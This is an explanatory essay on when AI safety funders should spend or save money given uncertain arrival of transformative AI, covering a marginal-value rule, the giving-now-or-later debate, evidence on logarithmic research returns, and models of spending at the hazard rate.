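# When to spend research money if transformative AI may change what money is worth

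## What is the choice between spending now and spending later?

A philanthropic funder with a fixed fortune must decide how much to grant now and how much to keep for later. A funder who waits can invest the money, give away more of it, and perhaps know better what to fund. But other backers may have funded the best projects by then, and the funder may lose the chance to spend the money at all. Donors debated this choice for years, using examples such as malaria nets and century-old endowments. The prospect of very powerful artificial intelligence has reopened the debate, especially among funders of AI safety research, which aims to keep such systems from causing serious harm.

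Suppose a funder has $100 million and will receive no more donations. It could front-load its spending, with most of the money spent in the first years, say $70 million in the first three. It could instead spread the spending, either as a level $10 million a year for a decade or at a steady spending rate (the share of remaining capital spent each year). Or it could save for later by funding the few things that cannot wait, investing the rest, and spending it at some future point, for instance when AI systems can do research for hire.

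### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The phrase comes from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, which adopted it in 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser admits that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Holden Karnofsky's early examples included systems that outperform humans in a wide array of jobs and systems that make major contributions to science. But *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what it would take for such advances to bring about change on that scale. Because the definition is loose, two funders who agree about the technology may still expect transformative AI at different dates.

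An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and progress speeds up sharply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) discusses it separately from the technology and industrial explosions that might follow. A funder could therefore still have money, and uses for it, at several stages of the transition.

The arrival hazard is the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. A constant hazard of 10% leaves a 59% chance of no arrival after five years and 35% after ten. Marginal value is the good that one more dollar does, given what the funder and everyone else have already spent. It usually falls as spending rises, since a sensible funder pays for the best projects first. (Many people take research returns to be logarithmic, so that each doubling of the total adds the same benefit.)

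### The rule for one dollar

The basic rule compares two uses of the same dollar. The funder should spend now until the marginal value of a dollar today has fallen to the investment growth of a saved dollar, times the chance that the funder can still use it, times its marginal value at that later date:

marginal value now = growth × chance still usable × marginal value later

If the left side is smaller, the funder is funding too many projects today and should drop the weakest and save the money. Each dollar saved raises the marginal value of spending now, because the remaining projects are better, and lowers the marginal value of spending later, because there will be more money for the same later projects. The funder should stop when the two sides are equal. If they are never equal, the funder should spend either everything now or nothing now.

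Suppose a dollar spent today has a value of 1. If saved, it grows tenfold and has a 50% chance of still being usable, but each dollar then does a tenth as much good as a dollar spent today. The saved dollar's expected value is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the funder should spend now. In the table, one number changes at a time.

| Change | Value of a dollar today | Value of a saved dollar | Better choice |
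|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | Spend |
| Growth is thirtyfold | 1 | 30 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.5 | Save |
| The money is certain to be usable | 1 | 10 × 1 × 0.1 = 1 | Either |
| Later dollars do three-tenths as much good | 1 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.5 | Save |
| Today's best projects already have funding | 0.4 | 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | Save |

In the third row, saving only ties with spending now. A probability cannot rise above 1, so a funder who starts at 50% can at most double what saving is worth by making the money safer. Growth and later value have no such limit, and most of the disagreement is about them.

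Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose investments grow nineteenfold in the half of cases where the money ends up useless, and do not grow at all in the other half. Average growth is still tenfold, but the saved dollar is worth only 0.05. The rule should therefore take both growth and later value from the cases where the funder can still spend. This requirement is awkward for AI because the fastest transitions might bring both the largest gains on AI shares and the least time to use them.

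### The older debate on giving now or later

The best-known case for waiting is the economist Philip Trammell's. In his interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...*, he starts from compound growth. The US stock market has returned over 7% a year after inflation for a century, and at that rate money doubles about every decade and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred years. Helping people also gets more expensive as they grow richer, but Trammell thinks this happens more slowly because people are impatient. They discount their own future welfare, and that of their descendants even more. Suppose people are indifferent between a dollar now and $1.06 next year, while a given benefit costs only 4% more next year. The difference of two percentage points reflects impatience, so a funder who values welfare next year as much as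 welfare now gains about 2% by waiting a year, and the gain compounds.

He also argues that later donors will know more, just as today's donors know about germs and bed nets and those of two centuries ago did not. His other argument is that the most pivotal moment in history is unlikely to be now, so a patient fund should save its money for a crisis or a constitutional convention whose effects would last for centuries. On this view, even a severe emergency is a poor reason to spend if governments and impatient donors will fund the response anyway. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) gives a formal version of this argument, in which a patient funder and an impatient one support the same public good. In the simplest settings, the impatient funder pays for everything up to some date and the patient one pays for everything after it.

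Some objections are fundamental. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) notes that poor people who receive cash today could invest it in an index fund themselves. If they would rather not, a patient funder overrides their preference for having the money sooner, and whether that is good or bad depends on whose impatience should count. Other objections are practical. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to grow for two hundred years, and by 1990 the funds had reached $5 million and $2.3 million. This growth was respectable but not astronomical, and Trammell attributes part of the shortfall to Boston's choice of low-return municipal bonds.

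The *Investing to give report* (2020) from Founders Pledge, which advises its members on giving, compared donating $1 million at once with investing it for ten years. It multiplied financial returns by the fund's persistence and by the change in cost-effectiveness, much as the rule above does. It estimated a 70% chance that investing would beat giving at once, and an average ratio of nine to one in favour of investing, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40. Ordinary market growth, roughly a doubling in a decade before inflation, accounts for most of the 70%. The high average comes largely from the upper tail, where some of the experts surveyed thought that learning might raise cost-effectiveness more than tenfold. That average is weak support for a decision because it rests on a small expert survey about a young field, and Founders Pledge did not claim to be confident that investing was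 better.

The opposing case is that good opportunities get used up. MacAskill (2019) argues in *When should an effective altruist donate?* that the world is getting richer and solving its cheapest problems first. Eradicating smallpox cost about $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, or about $27 a life, while polio and measles have proved harder and more expensive. New opportunities also appear, but he guesses that depletion outweighs this. He also doubts that investment growth deserves as much attention as it gets. Thirty years at 7% multiplies a donation by about 7.5, whereas saving a life cost about $3,500 through bed nets when he wrote and about $7 million at the margin of US government spending. This compares two programmes at one moment, so it shows how much finding a better programme can be worth but not how often such discoveries happen.

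Waiting can be better than giving now even when opportunities are getting worse, under a strategy MacAskill calls "watch then pounce". In his toy model, the best current project is worth 1 and loses 20% of its value each year, but each year brings a 10% chance of a new project worth 2. After seven years there is a 52% chance that one has appeared, so waiting for it is worth 1.04, slightly more than giving today. This assumes the money stays useful. If there is also a 20% chance each year that transformative AI arrives, and its arrival makes money useless, the same calculation keeps the value of waiting below 0.75, however long the funder is prepared to wait.

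Another reply is that grants can be investments too. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later*, an essay for people who give great weight to the far future, points out that much of their spending goes on research, careers and community-building, in the hope of attracting more people and money. The author judges that the best of these grants have grown in value faster than the stock market. A commenter replies that an iron roof bought by a poor household also beats the market for a while, but the gains then spread through the economy and grow at the average rate. A grant works as an investment only if what it produces stays with people who share the donor's aims. For a safety funder, training a researcher meets that condition if the researcher is still working on the problem when the answers are needed.

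### What transformative AI changes

Most of this older argument assumed that the world would change slowly. MacAskill listed the risk that a catastrophe makes money worthless among his minor considerations, and cited a climate review that set the yearly chance of human extinction at 0.1%. At that yearly risk, money has a 97% chance of lasting thirty years, compared with about 4% if the yearly risk is 10%. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a spending model in which the arrival date of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person in all areas) is uncertain, and concludes that funders should be spending faster than they were. *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, a more recent restatement of the case for waiting, concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time.

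The rule depends on the chance that saved money becomes useless, though, which is different from the chance that transformative AI arrives. A fund could be left with nothing to buy after an AI takeover, a war, or a transition so fast that the important questions are settled before any grant takes effect. However, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation between Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson about early-stage research, argues that AGI is not a hard deadline and that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion. Donors who save also need to keep the same intentions until then. MacAskill and Davidson discuss giving the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with a binding constitution, which protects against donors changing their minds but gives up some freedom to respond to events.

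Growth could be far higher than in the older models. The same conversation gives 10 to 100 times as a plausible range of returns for a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously, on the view that markets have not priced it in. If the other two factors in the worked example stay the same, that range makes a saved dollar worth 0.5 to 5 of today's dollars. Growth could also be lower if AI disappoints investors or a government takes most of the gains.

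It is harder to tell whether an extra dollar will do more or less good later. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes a shift from an economy in which human intelligence is the bottleneck to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. A funder could then buy research from AI systems by the hour instead of waiting for organisations to hire, which slows their growth today. Prices would also shift, and a donor who adapted faster than large institutions might find very good bargains for a time. But newly rich donors might reach them first, and a richer world may have fewer urgent problems that money can fix. MacAskill worries that scaling up philanthropy depends on learning from real projects one after another, a process that no amount of AI thinking would speed up.

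A dollar spent today is worth more if some research has to be finished before the transition, or if it takes years whatever the budget. It is worth less when a large funder has already paid for the good proposals and has few capable people left to hire. A small donor can fund the best project still lacking money with little effect on the value of the next dollar, while a donor with billions soon has to fund weaker projects. That fits Forethought's view that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Advice for large donors varies widely. MacAskill's draft estimate is that such a donor might give 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for 30–50%.

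## Why might research returns be logarithmic in the money spent?

The rule for one dollar depends on how quickly marginal value falls as spending rises, and funders seldom have data on that. Many assume that research has logarithmic returns, so marginal value halves each time total spending doubles. The theoretical argument for this assumption is mostly about ignorance, and it is easiest to see with a single problem.

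### One problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows, even to the nearest power of ten, what it would cost to build an economical fusion reactor or to prove the Goldbach conjecture, an old claim about prime numbers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a simple model for such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In his model, each problem has a spending threshold, called its difficulty. Spending less achieves nothing, and reaching the threshold solves the whole problem. The funder doesn't know where the threshold is, so the chance of success, averaged over the possible thresholds, rises gradually with spending.

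For a funder with very little idea of the difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every order of magnitude between a lower limit A and an upper limit B as equally likely. The chance that a total of R is enough is then the share of that range, on a logarithmic scale, that lies below R:

chance of success = log(R/A) / log(B/A)

Suppose A is $1 million and B is $10 billion. Going from A to B takes four tenfold increases in spending, so each one adds 25 percentage points.

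| Total spent | Chance of success | Gain from another $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0% | 7.5 points |
| $10 million | 25% | 1.0 point |
| $100 million | 50% | 0.11 points |
| $1 billion | 75% | 0.011 points |
| $10 billion | 100% | None |

Each doubling of total spending adds about 7.5 points, whether the total goes from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The gain from one more dollar is 1/(R × ln(B/A)), where R is the amount already spent and ln is the natural logarithm, so the gain is inversely proportional to R.

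A large error in the guess about B changes the value of a doubling only modestly. If the hardest plausible case costs $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, a doubling adds 5 percentage points instead of 7.5. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on comparing causes, extends this reasoning. If doubling the resources typically gives a 10% chance of a solution, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach the same 10%, and few solvable problems are that hard.

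Beliefs about difficulty are rarely flat across the whole range and usually peak in the middle. Cotton-Barratt's test for using the model is roughly that no tenfold range should hold more than 30% of the probability, which the example passes. In the case he draws, the flat approximation is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The approximation is crude, but probably better than a confident single guess.

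The table gives the chances before anyone starts work. If $100 million has been spent and the problem is still open, the cheaper half of the range is ruled out and the chances for the rest must add up to 100%, so each doubling of spending now adds 15 percentage points. Marginal value also falls more slowly, dropping fivefold instead of tenfold as failed spending rises from $100 million to $1 billion. This slower decline comes from assuming that $10 billion will certainly be enough, which few people would grant for fusion or the Goldbach conjecture. A Pareto distribution avoids this assumption because it has no upper limit. After R of failed spending, the gain from another dollar is α/R, where α is a constant that reflects how tractable the problem is, so marginal value again halves with each doubling. But the Pareto distribution still assumes that enough money would solve any problem, and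 some problems are impossible.

### Whose spending counts

R includes everyone's money, because the cost of a solution does not depend on who pays for it. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* works through this case for applications including AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. If the rest of the world will spend z₀ and a funder's contribution raises the total to z₁, the funder adds log(z₁/z₀)/log(B/A) to the chance of success. In the example above, a funder who adds $100 million to other people's $1 billion adds about 1 percentage point. If that funder ignored the other spending and counted its $100 million from zero, it would estimate a gain of 50 percentage points.

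For a funder in this position, returns on its own grants barely diminish. Doubling its giving from $100 million to $200 million roughly doubles the gain, from about 1 point to about 2.

The total should also include money that others will spend before the answer is needed, which has to be forecast. Work by companies, governments and unpaid researchers should count too if it bears on the same problem. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that other funders do not react to a grant, but acknowledges that it might attract more money by showing that the problem is worthwhile, or might eventually lead others to put in less.

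When a problem has no deadline, a grant mostly brings forward a solution that someone would have reached anyway. In Cotton-Barratt's fusion example, he supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total resources reach 100 times today's. Dividing the yearly benefit by the yearly spending and by ln(100), then multiplying by one half, gives about $22 of benefit per dollar. He describes these numbers as rough and in need of better research. For AI safety, an earlier solution helps only if it arrives before people need it. If they need it soon, less work will have accumulated by then, so an extra unit of work is worth more (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015).

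### From one problem to a field

Most research budgets pay for work on many problems, some of which get solved. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that a field with many problems should show logarithmic returns in what it actually achieves, as well as in what funders expect beforehand. By "law" he means a good first approximation over a reasonable range, as with Moore's law.

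The argument depends on several assumptions, which Cotton-Barratt sets out in a companion essay on the theory. The problems must be one-off and not too similar, and their difficulties must range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. Harder problems must be, on average, neither more nor less valuable than easier ones. No single discovery can be worth far more than the next best. If one were, the field's returns would jump when someone made it, and the model for one problem would be a better guide.

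Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the cheapest spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each set adds the same value but costs ten times as much as the one before, so total value grows roughly with the logarithm of spending.

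Even if researchers know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel, they still solve the easy ones first. If they know both costs and benefits, they start with the problems that have the highest ratio of benefit to cost, and these ratios also range over several orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt modeled the parallel case in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When spending doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 units, marginal returns fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. The results differ from the logarithmic prediction because the model runs short of problems and effort concentrates on the few that remain. He doubts that this happens much in practice, since more work in a field usually raises more questions.

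The assumption about value is more doubtful. If each $100 million problem in the example were worth ten times as much as a $10 million problem, and each $10 million problem were worth ten times as much as a $1 million problem, returns would not diminish. If the easiest problems were the most valuable, which Cotton-Barratt says is sometimes true, returns would diminish faster than logarithmically.

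### Growing budgets and steady progress

If returns are logarithmic, a field whose resources grow by a fixed percentage each year should make the same amount of progress every year. This is easier to check against history than the law itself. Cotton-Barratt illustrates it with medical research. Suppose resources grow by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by about six months a decade. Each 3% increase in resources then corresponds to 0.6 months of extra healthy life, and a doubling, which takes about 23 years, corresponds to about 14 months. The calculation credits research with the whole gain in health, so it is an example of how to use the law, not a measurement of what medical research achieves.

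"Resources" could mean all the money spent to date or each year's budget. When yearly spending has grown at a constant rate for a long time, the accumulated total grows at the same rate, so logarithmic returns to either would produce steady progress. Most of the historical evidence comes from fields that were growing this way, so it doesn't show whether returns are logarithmic in total spending or in the yearly budget.

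### Discoveries, drugs and production costs

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher also arrived at logarithmic returns in *Scientific Progress* (1978), but from historical observation. According to Cotton-Barratt, Rescher inferred them from first-rate discoveries arriving at a steady pace while resources grow exponentially, and explained the pattern by arguing that progress depends on the limits of scientific instruments. Cotton-Barratt found this work only after his own theory had led him to search for it, so he did not build the theory to fit Rescher's counts. However, the counts depend on which discoveries are judged first-rate. If historians pick roughly the same number of great discoveries for each decade, the total will grow linearly whatever the underlying returns are.

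New drug approvals in the United States have also risen roughly linearly while the resources behind them grew exponentially. Approvals are a more objective measure than great discoveries, but Cotton-Barratt concedes that the exhaustion of easy targets may not explain the whole pattern. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives an example from mathematics, where a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures is proved each year while the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. The Pareto version of the single-problem model predicts this, since each doubling of total effort gives an unsolved problem the same chance of being solved.

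Experience curves are also evidence for the law. Each time production of a good doubles, its cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage, which varies from good to good. The law predicts this if learning effort is proportional to production and each breakthrough cuts the cost by the same percentage. For instance, if each doubling of production brings one breakthrough and each breakthrough cuts the cost by a fifth, the cost goes from 100 to 80 to 64. Both assumptions are plausible, but the prediction depends on them as well as on the law, so experience curves support the law only indirectly.

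### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The largest body of data comes from economists. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, so productivity is constant if a constant number of researchers can sustain a constant percentage growth rate. The paper found that productivity was falling sharply in almost every case it examined. The table combines its figures with those in *Economy-boosting ideas are increasingly hard to find*, a summary from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

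| Area | Growth in research effort | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density, since the early 1970s | More than 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Corn and soybean yields | Almost 24-fold | About 5% |
| Cotton and wheat yields | 6- to 10-fold | About 5% |
| Life expectancy, since 1950 | Almost 16-fold | About 5% |
| Whole US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | 5.1% |

They also found a decline in more than 85% of the companies in their sample, averaging around 10% a year, though they trust these data less than the case studies.

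For the whole economy, research productivity fell by a factor of 41, because research effort grew by a factor of 23 and economic growth slowed by a factor of less than 2. Growth held fairly steady while the number of researchers multiplied, as the corollary predicts if each percentage gain in productivity counts as one unit of progress.

But much depends on that choice of unit. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while the number of researchers grew by about 7%. Measured in percentage gains, progress was steady while effort grew exponentially, but the number of transistors per chip grew much faster than effort, so returns measured in transistors were increasing. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

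An essay published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, makes the same point with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, yields rose by a fairly constant 1.5 bushels per acre per year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150, while agricultural research stayed about level. The percentage gain fell from 1.5% to 1.0% a year, so ideas became harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' standard, but not if progress is measured in bushels. The two accounts also measure effort differently, since Bloom and colleagues count corn research, which they find grew many times over, while the essay counts agricultural research as a whole. Neither measure of progress is quite what a safety funder needs, because its benefit is something like a lower chance of catastrophe, for which nobody has a historical series.

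*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent challenge. It follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years and separates two steps that earlier work had combined, from research to ideas and from ideas to growth. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the percentage increase in patents that goes with a 1% increase in research was flat or rising. The link between patents and firms' productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for declined. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

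If patents are a fair count of ideas, these results fit poorly with the logarithmic law. Under the law, a 1% increase in research should raise output by 0.43% when total research is ten times the lower limit, but by only 0.22% when it is a hundred times the limit. One reply is that the law was always about first-rate results. Rescher expected lower-quality output to grow faster, and Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, found constant or increasing returns in nineteenth-century mathematics when he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms. But the 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* also reports little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patenting, which weakens this reply. Still, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since a firm can choose to patent more or less of what it discovers,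 and a patent from 1980 need not represent as much progress as one from 2020.

Whether research has become less efficient is still disputed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity, which do not rise and fall together, and notes the objection that the apparent decline reflects less disruptive technology rather than less efficient research. The economic data are fairly good evidence that effort has had to grow to sustain steady percentage gains. They are much weaker evidence that returns follow a logarithm rather than some other curve that also flattens.

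Studies of individual grants suggest one such curve. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* examined highly successful researchers at a leading American institution and found that 10% more funding was associated with about 3.3% more publications and about 1.1% lower quality. If that relation held over a wide range, a researcher's output would grow roughly as the cube root of funding, so doubling the funding would yield about 26% more papers. But this describes what one researcher does with a larger budget, and a field can also spend its money on more researchers.

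### Where the law should fail

Cotton-Barratt expects returns to be higher than logarithmic early in a field's life and lower near the end, when few worthwhile problems are left. Wagner-Döbler's data fit the first prediction. He compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of people working in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. A logarithm fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, where a square root fitted better. Under a square root, quadrupling the workforce doubles the number of first-rate contributors, so each doubling of the workforce adds more of them than the one before. The relation also fluctuated strongly over time, which he took as a sign that science advances in cycles. Cotton-Barratt is unsure how well the number of first-rate contributors indicates progress.

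The three curves give fairly similar advice about small changes and very different advice about large ones.

| Benefit grows with | Marginal value after the total doubles | Marginal value after the total grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the total | 50% of before | 1% of before |
| Cube root of the total | 63% of before | About 5% of before |
| Square root of the total | 71% of before | 10% of before |

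Other exceptions arise because funders know something about the problem. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of clearing rubbish from a yard, where each load costs about the same to remove until the yard is empty, so returns are linear. Teleportation may be impossible, and nobody knows how to pursue it even if it is possible, so doubling the budget would achieve almost nothing. A commenter on the essay gives a case where the minimum cost is known. When COVID-19 appeared, raising vaccine spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have solved the problem, because distribution to billions of people costs far more, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion plausibly could have.

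Very neglected fields may also lack anyone to fund. Another commenter investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and could not find any organisations working on it. Money might eventually create some, but the first few million dollars would buy less than a logarithmic model implies. Cotton-Barratt expects high early returns instead, and the two views could each be right about different fields. The first competent researcher in a new field can choose from all the easy problems, but only after someone has found and trained them.

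### Which curve describes AI safety research?

AI safety is a young field, and parts of it still lack agreed questions. In 2022, a commenter on the tractability essay estimated that several years of technical alignment research amounted to about 100,000 hours, or some fifty working years, but noted that the number of researchers had since grown. The commenter also described the work as building a new field and not just applying existing tools. That sounds like the early phase in which Wagner-Döbler found a square-root relationship. But a field's position on the curve depends on how much of its range of problems it has covered, and a large budget can move it along quickly.

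In 2026, Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, made the most specific estimate. He put the yearly spending of AI safety nonprofits at about $1 billion and judged that doubling it would roughly halve marginal effectiveness, for two reasons. The next people and organisations funded would be weaker than those already funded. And even if everyone were equally skilled, the first hundred people in a field would work on more important problems than the tenth hundred.

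A logarithm predicts this halving, whereas a square root predicts a fall of only 29%. Stein-Perlman also thinks the best opportunities still open are several times worse than the average dollar already being spent, which looks logarithmic too. Under a square root, the average dollar does twice as much good as the marginal one, while on a logarithmic curve that starts at $1 million and has reached $1 billion, it does about seven times as much. Both figures are one person's judgement, not measurements, and they presumably come from the same overall impression of the field, so their agreement adds little. They also concern spending per year, whereas Cotton-Barratt's formula for a single problem uses everything spent so far.

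Returns per dollar could fall faster than returns per researcher. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their figures measure research effort rather than money. In a small field with few experienced people, part of any new budget goes into higher salaries for the same work, so doubling the money less than doubles the research. Cotton-Barratt similarly notes that a problem also needs a pool of people willing to work on it, which is not a monetary resource.

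However, the hardest safety problems may be the most valuable to solve. Methods that work on systems far more capable than people might cost much more to find than methods that work on today's models, but also matter much more. That would violate Cotton-Barratt's assumption that value and difficulty are unrelated, and returns would diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. If most of the value lies in one such problem, the field's actual returns will not be smooth, and the logarithm describes only what a funder should expect beforehand.

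The logarithm is a reasonable default for a funder who might double the field's total funding, because marginal value would then fall by between 29% and 50% on the curves above. For a group of donors who might multiply the total a hundredfold, the marginal values on those curves differ by a factor of ten, and the evidence so far is too thin to choose between them.

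## Do logarithmic returns favour spreading the money or spending it early?

The answer depends on whether the logarithm applies to each year's budget, as in Stein-Perlman's estimate, or to everything spent so far, as in Cotton-Barratt's law. In the first case, a flow model, diminishing returns start afresh each year, and the yearly benefits add up. In the second, a stock model, the benefit depends on all the research accumulated by the time people need it, so a dollar spent ten years ago counts as much as one spent last week.

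A small example shows how much the two models can differ. A funder has $100 to spend over two periods. Savings grow tenfold by period two, but there is a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives first and ends useful spending. The funder spends $x now and saves the rest. Except where a source is named, the results below are calculated from these assumptions.

### The flow model

The funder gets log x from period one for certain. Period two's benefit is log(10(100 − x)), and the funder has a 50% chance of getting it. The aim is therefore to maximise

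log x + 0.5 log(10(100 − x))

The best x is $67, which leaves $33 to grow to $333. Another dollar spent now would add 1/67, or 0.015. A saved dollar becomes ten dollars, each of which adds 1/333 if usable. With a 50% chance of being usable, the ten dollars also add 0.015 on average, so the two sides of the rule for one dollar are equal.

The tenfold growth does not affect the answer. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the second term equals 0.5 log 10 + 0.5 log(100 − x), and 0.5 log 10 is the same whatever the funder chooses. Growth gives the funder ten times as many dollars to spend in period two, but at ten times the spending each extra dollar does a tenth as much good, so the two effects cancel exactly. The funder would still spend $67 now if savings only doubled or if they grew a hundredfold.

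The growth doesn't have to be certain either. Merton (1971), in *Consumption and Portfolio Rules*, studied how a person should spend and invest over a lifetime, and found that with logarithmic utility the spending rule stays the same under different assumptions about how asset prices behave. For a funder in the flow model, a bet on AI shares is therefore no reason to spend faster or slower, whether or not it is a good investment.

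### The stock model

Suppose the field has already done $100 worth of research. If AI arrives early, the total is 100 + x. If it arrives late, the funder has also spent the savings, and the total is 100 + x + 10(100 − x). The aim is now to maximise

0.5 log(100 + x) + 0.5 log(100 + x + 10(100 − x))

The best amount to spend early, x, is only $11. Investing the other $89 brings the total to $1,000 if AI is late, so a dollar of early research adds very little in that case. About nine-tenths of that dollar's expected value comes from the case where AI is early and the total is only $111.

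The stock model is also much more sensitive to the chance of early arrival.

| Chance that AI arrives first | Spend now, flow model | Spend now, stock model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $57 | $0 |
| 45% | $65 | $0 |
| 50% | $67 | $11 |
| 70% | $77 | $56 |
| 90% | $91 | $100 |

So the stock model can be less patient than the flow model. As the chance that saved money becomes unusable rises from 45% to 90%, the funder in the stock model goes from saving everything to spending everything. At 90%, a saved dollar has a 10% chance of becoming ten usable dollars, so its expected value is one dollar and waiting has no advantage. In the flow model, the funder always saves something, because logarithmic returns make a period with no spending infinitely bad.

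Growth matters in the stock model because later dollars add to the same total as earlier ones and can replace them. With a 50% chance of early arrival, the funder spends all $100 now if savings would double, $50 if they would triple, $25 if they would grow fivefold and $11 if tenfold.

The amount of existing research matters just as much. If there were none, the funder would spend $56 now instead of $11, and even hundredfold growth would only lower that to $51. If there were already $125 worth or more, the funder would spend nothing now. Spending now ensures that some research exists if AI comes early, but an established field already has some. Most AI safety funders are adding to a total much larger than their own fortune.

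### Spending the hazard rate

Real funders choose a budget every year. Suppose there is a constant hazard h, the yearly chance that money stops being useful, and that investments return r a year. A funder with capital B who spends a constant share s of it each year has capital that grows at r − s. In the flow model, averaging the logarithm of spending over the possible arrival dates gives

ln B + ln s + (r − s)/h

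The last term is the growth rate multiplied by 1/h, the average wait. The return appears only as r/h, which does not depend on s. The rest, ln s − s/h, is largest when s = h. So the funder should spend the share h of remaining capital each year, whatever the investment return.

With $100 million and a 10% hazard, that means spending at a rate of $10 million a year at first. The return still affects later dollar amounts. At a 7% return, the fund and its yearly spending shrink by 3% a year, and at a 20% return they grow by 10% a year. After ten years, yearly spending would be about $7 million at the lower return and $27 million at the higher one, which is 10% of the remaining fund in both cases.

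This agrees with Trammell's published result that the best spending share for a sole funder is (rγ − r + δ)/γ, where δ is the yearly rate at which the funder discounts the future and γ measures how quickly marginal value falls. With logarithmic returns, γ = 1 and the share is δ. Trammell's δ represents impatience, but a hazard has the same effect. Merton proved that someone facing a constant risk of death should plan as if they will live forever and discount the future at the yearly death rate. de Kort (2016) credits an earlier version of this idea to the economist Yaari in 1965. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* multiplies the benefit of each period's consumption by the chance of surviving to enjoy it, just as the example multiplies the benefit in period two by 0.5.

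An impatient funder should add its impatience to the hazard. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a 2020 essay that applies the same formula to donors, argues against discounting future people's welfare but lists dangers besides AI, such as expropriation, a fund's drift away from its founder's values, and human extinction. Using forecasts that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2043, it puts AI's part of the hazard between 0.1% and about 3% a year. It also cites a very tentative 0.5% for the annual chance that a long-lived institution fails or changes its aims. With AI's part at 3%, a foundation would spend about 3.5% of its money a year. The essay estimates value drift among individual donors at roughly 10% a year, so they would spend about 13%.

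Those forecasts are old, but the loss from misjudging the hazard can be calculated. Trammell also works out what a funder would pay to avoid spending at the wrong rate. With a 10% hazard and logarithmic returns, his formula makes spending 20% a year, instead of the best rate of 10%, as bad as losing 26% of the fortune at the start. Spending 5% is as bad as losing 18%, and spending 3% is as bad as losing 40%. Moderate errors are therefore tolerable, and spending at half the best rate is somewhat better than spending at twice the best rate.

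The hazard itself may be uncertain. Huang, Milevsky and Salisbury (2011) solved the problem for retirees whose death rate changes unpredictably and who adjust their spending as they learn more about their health. With logarithmic utility, they start by spending the same share as retirees with a known death rate and the same overall survival curve. That share is one divided by the expected number of years left. Suppose a funder thinks that the hazard is equally likely to be 4% or 20%. Those hazards imply 25 and 5 useful years on average, so the expected number is 15 and the funder should begin by spending 6.7% a year. The average hazard of 12% would be too high a rate, because it ignores how long the money could last if the hazard turns out to be low. (Models that use a full range of arrival dates need more than a single hazard rate.)

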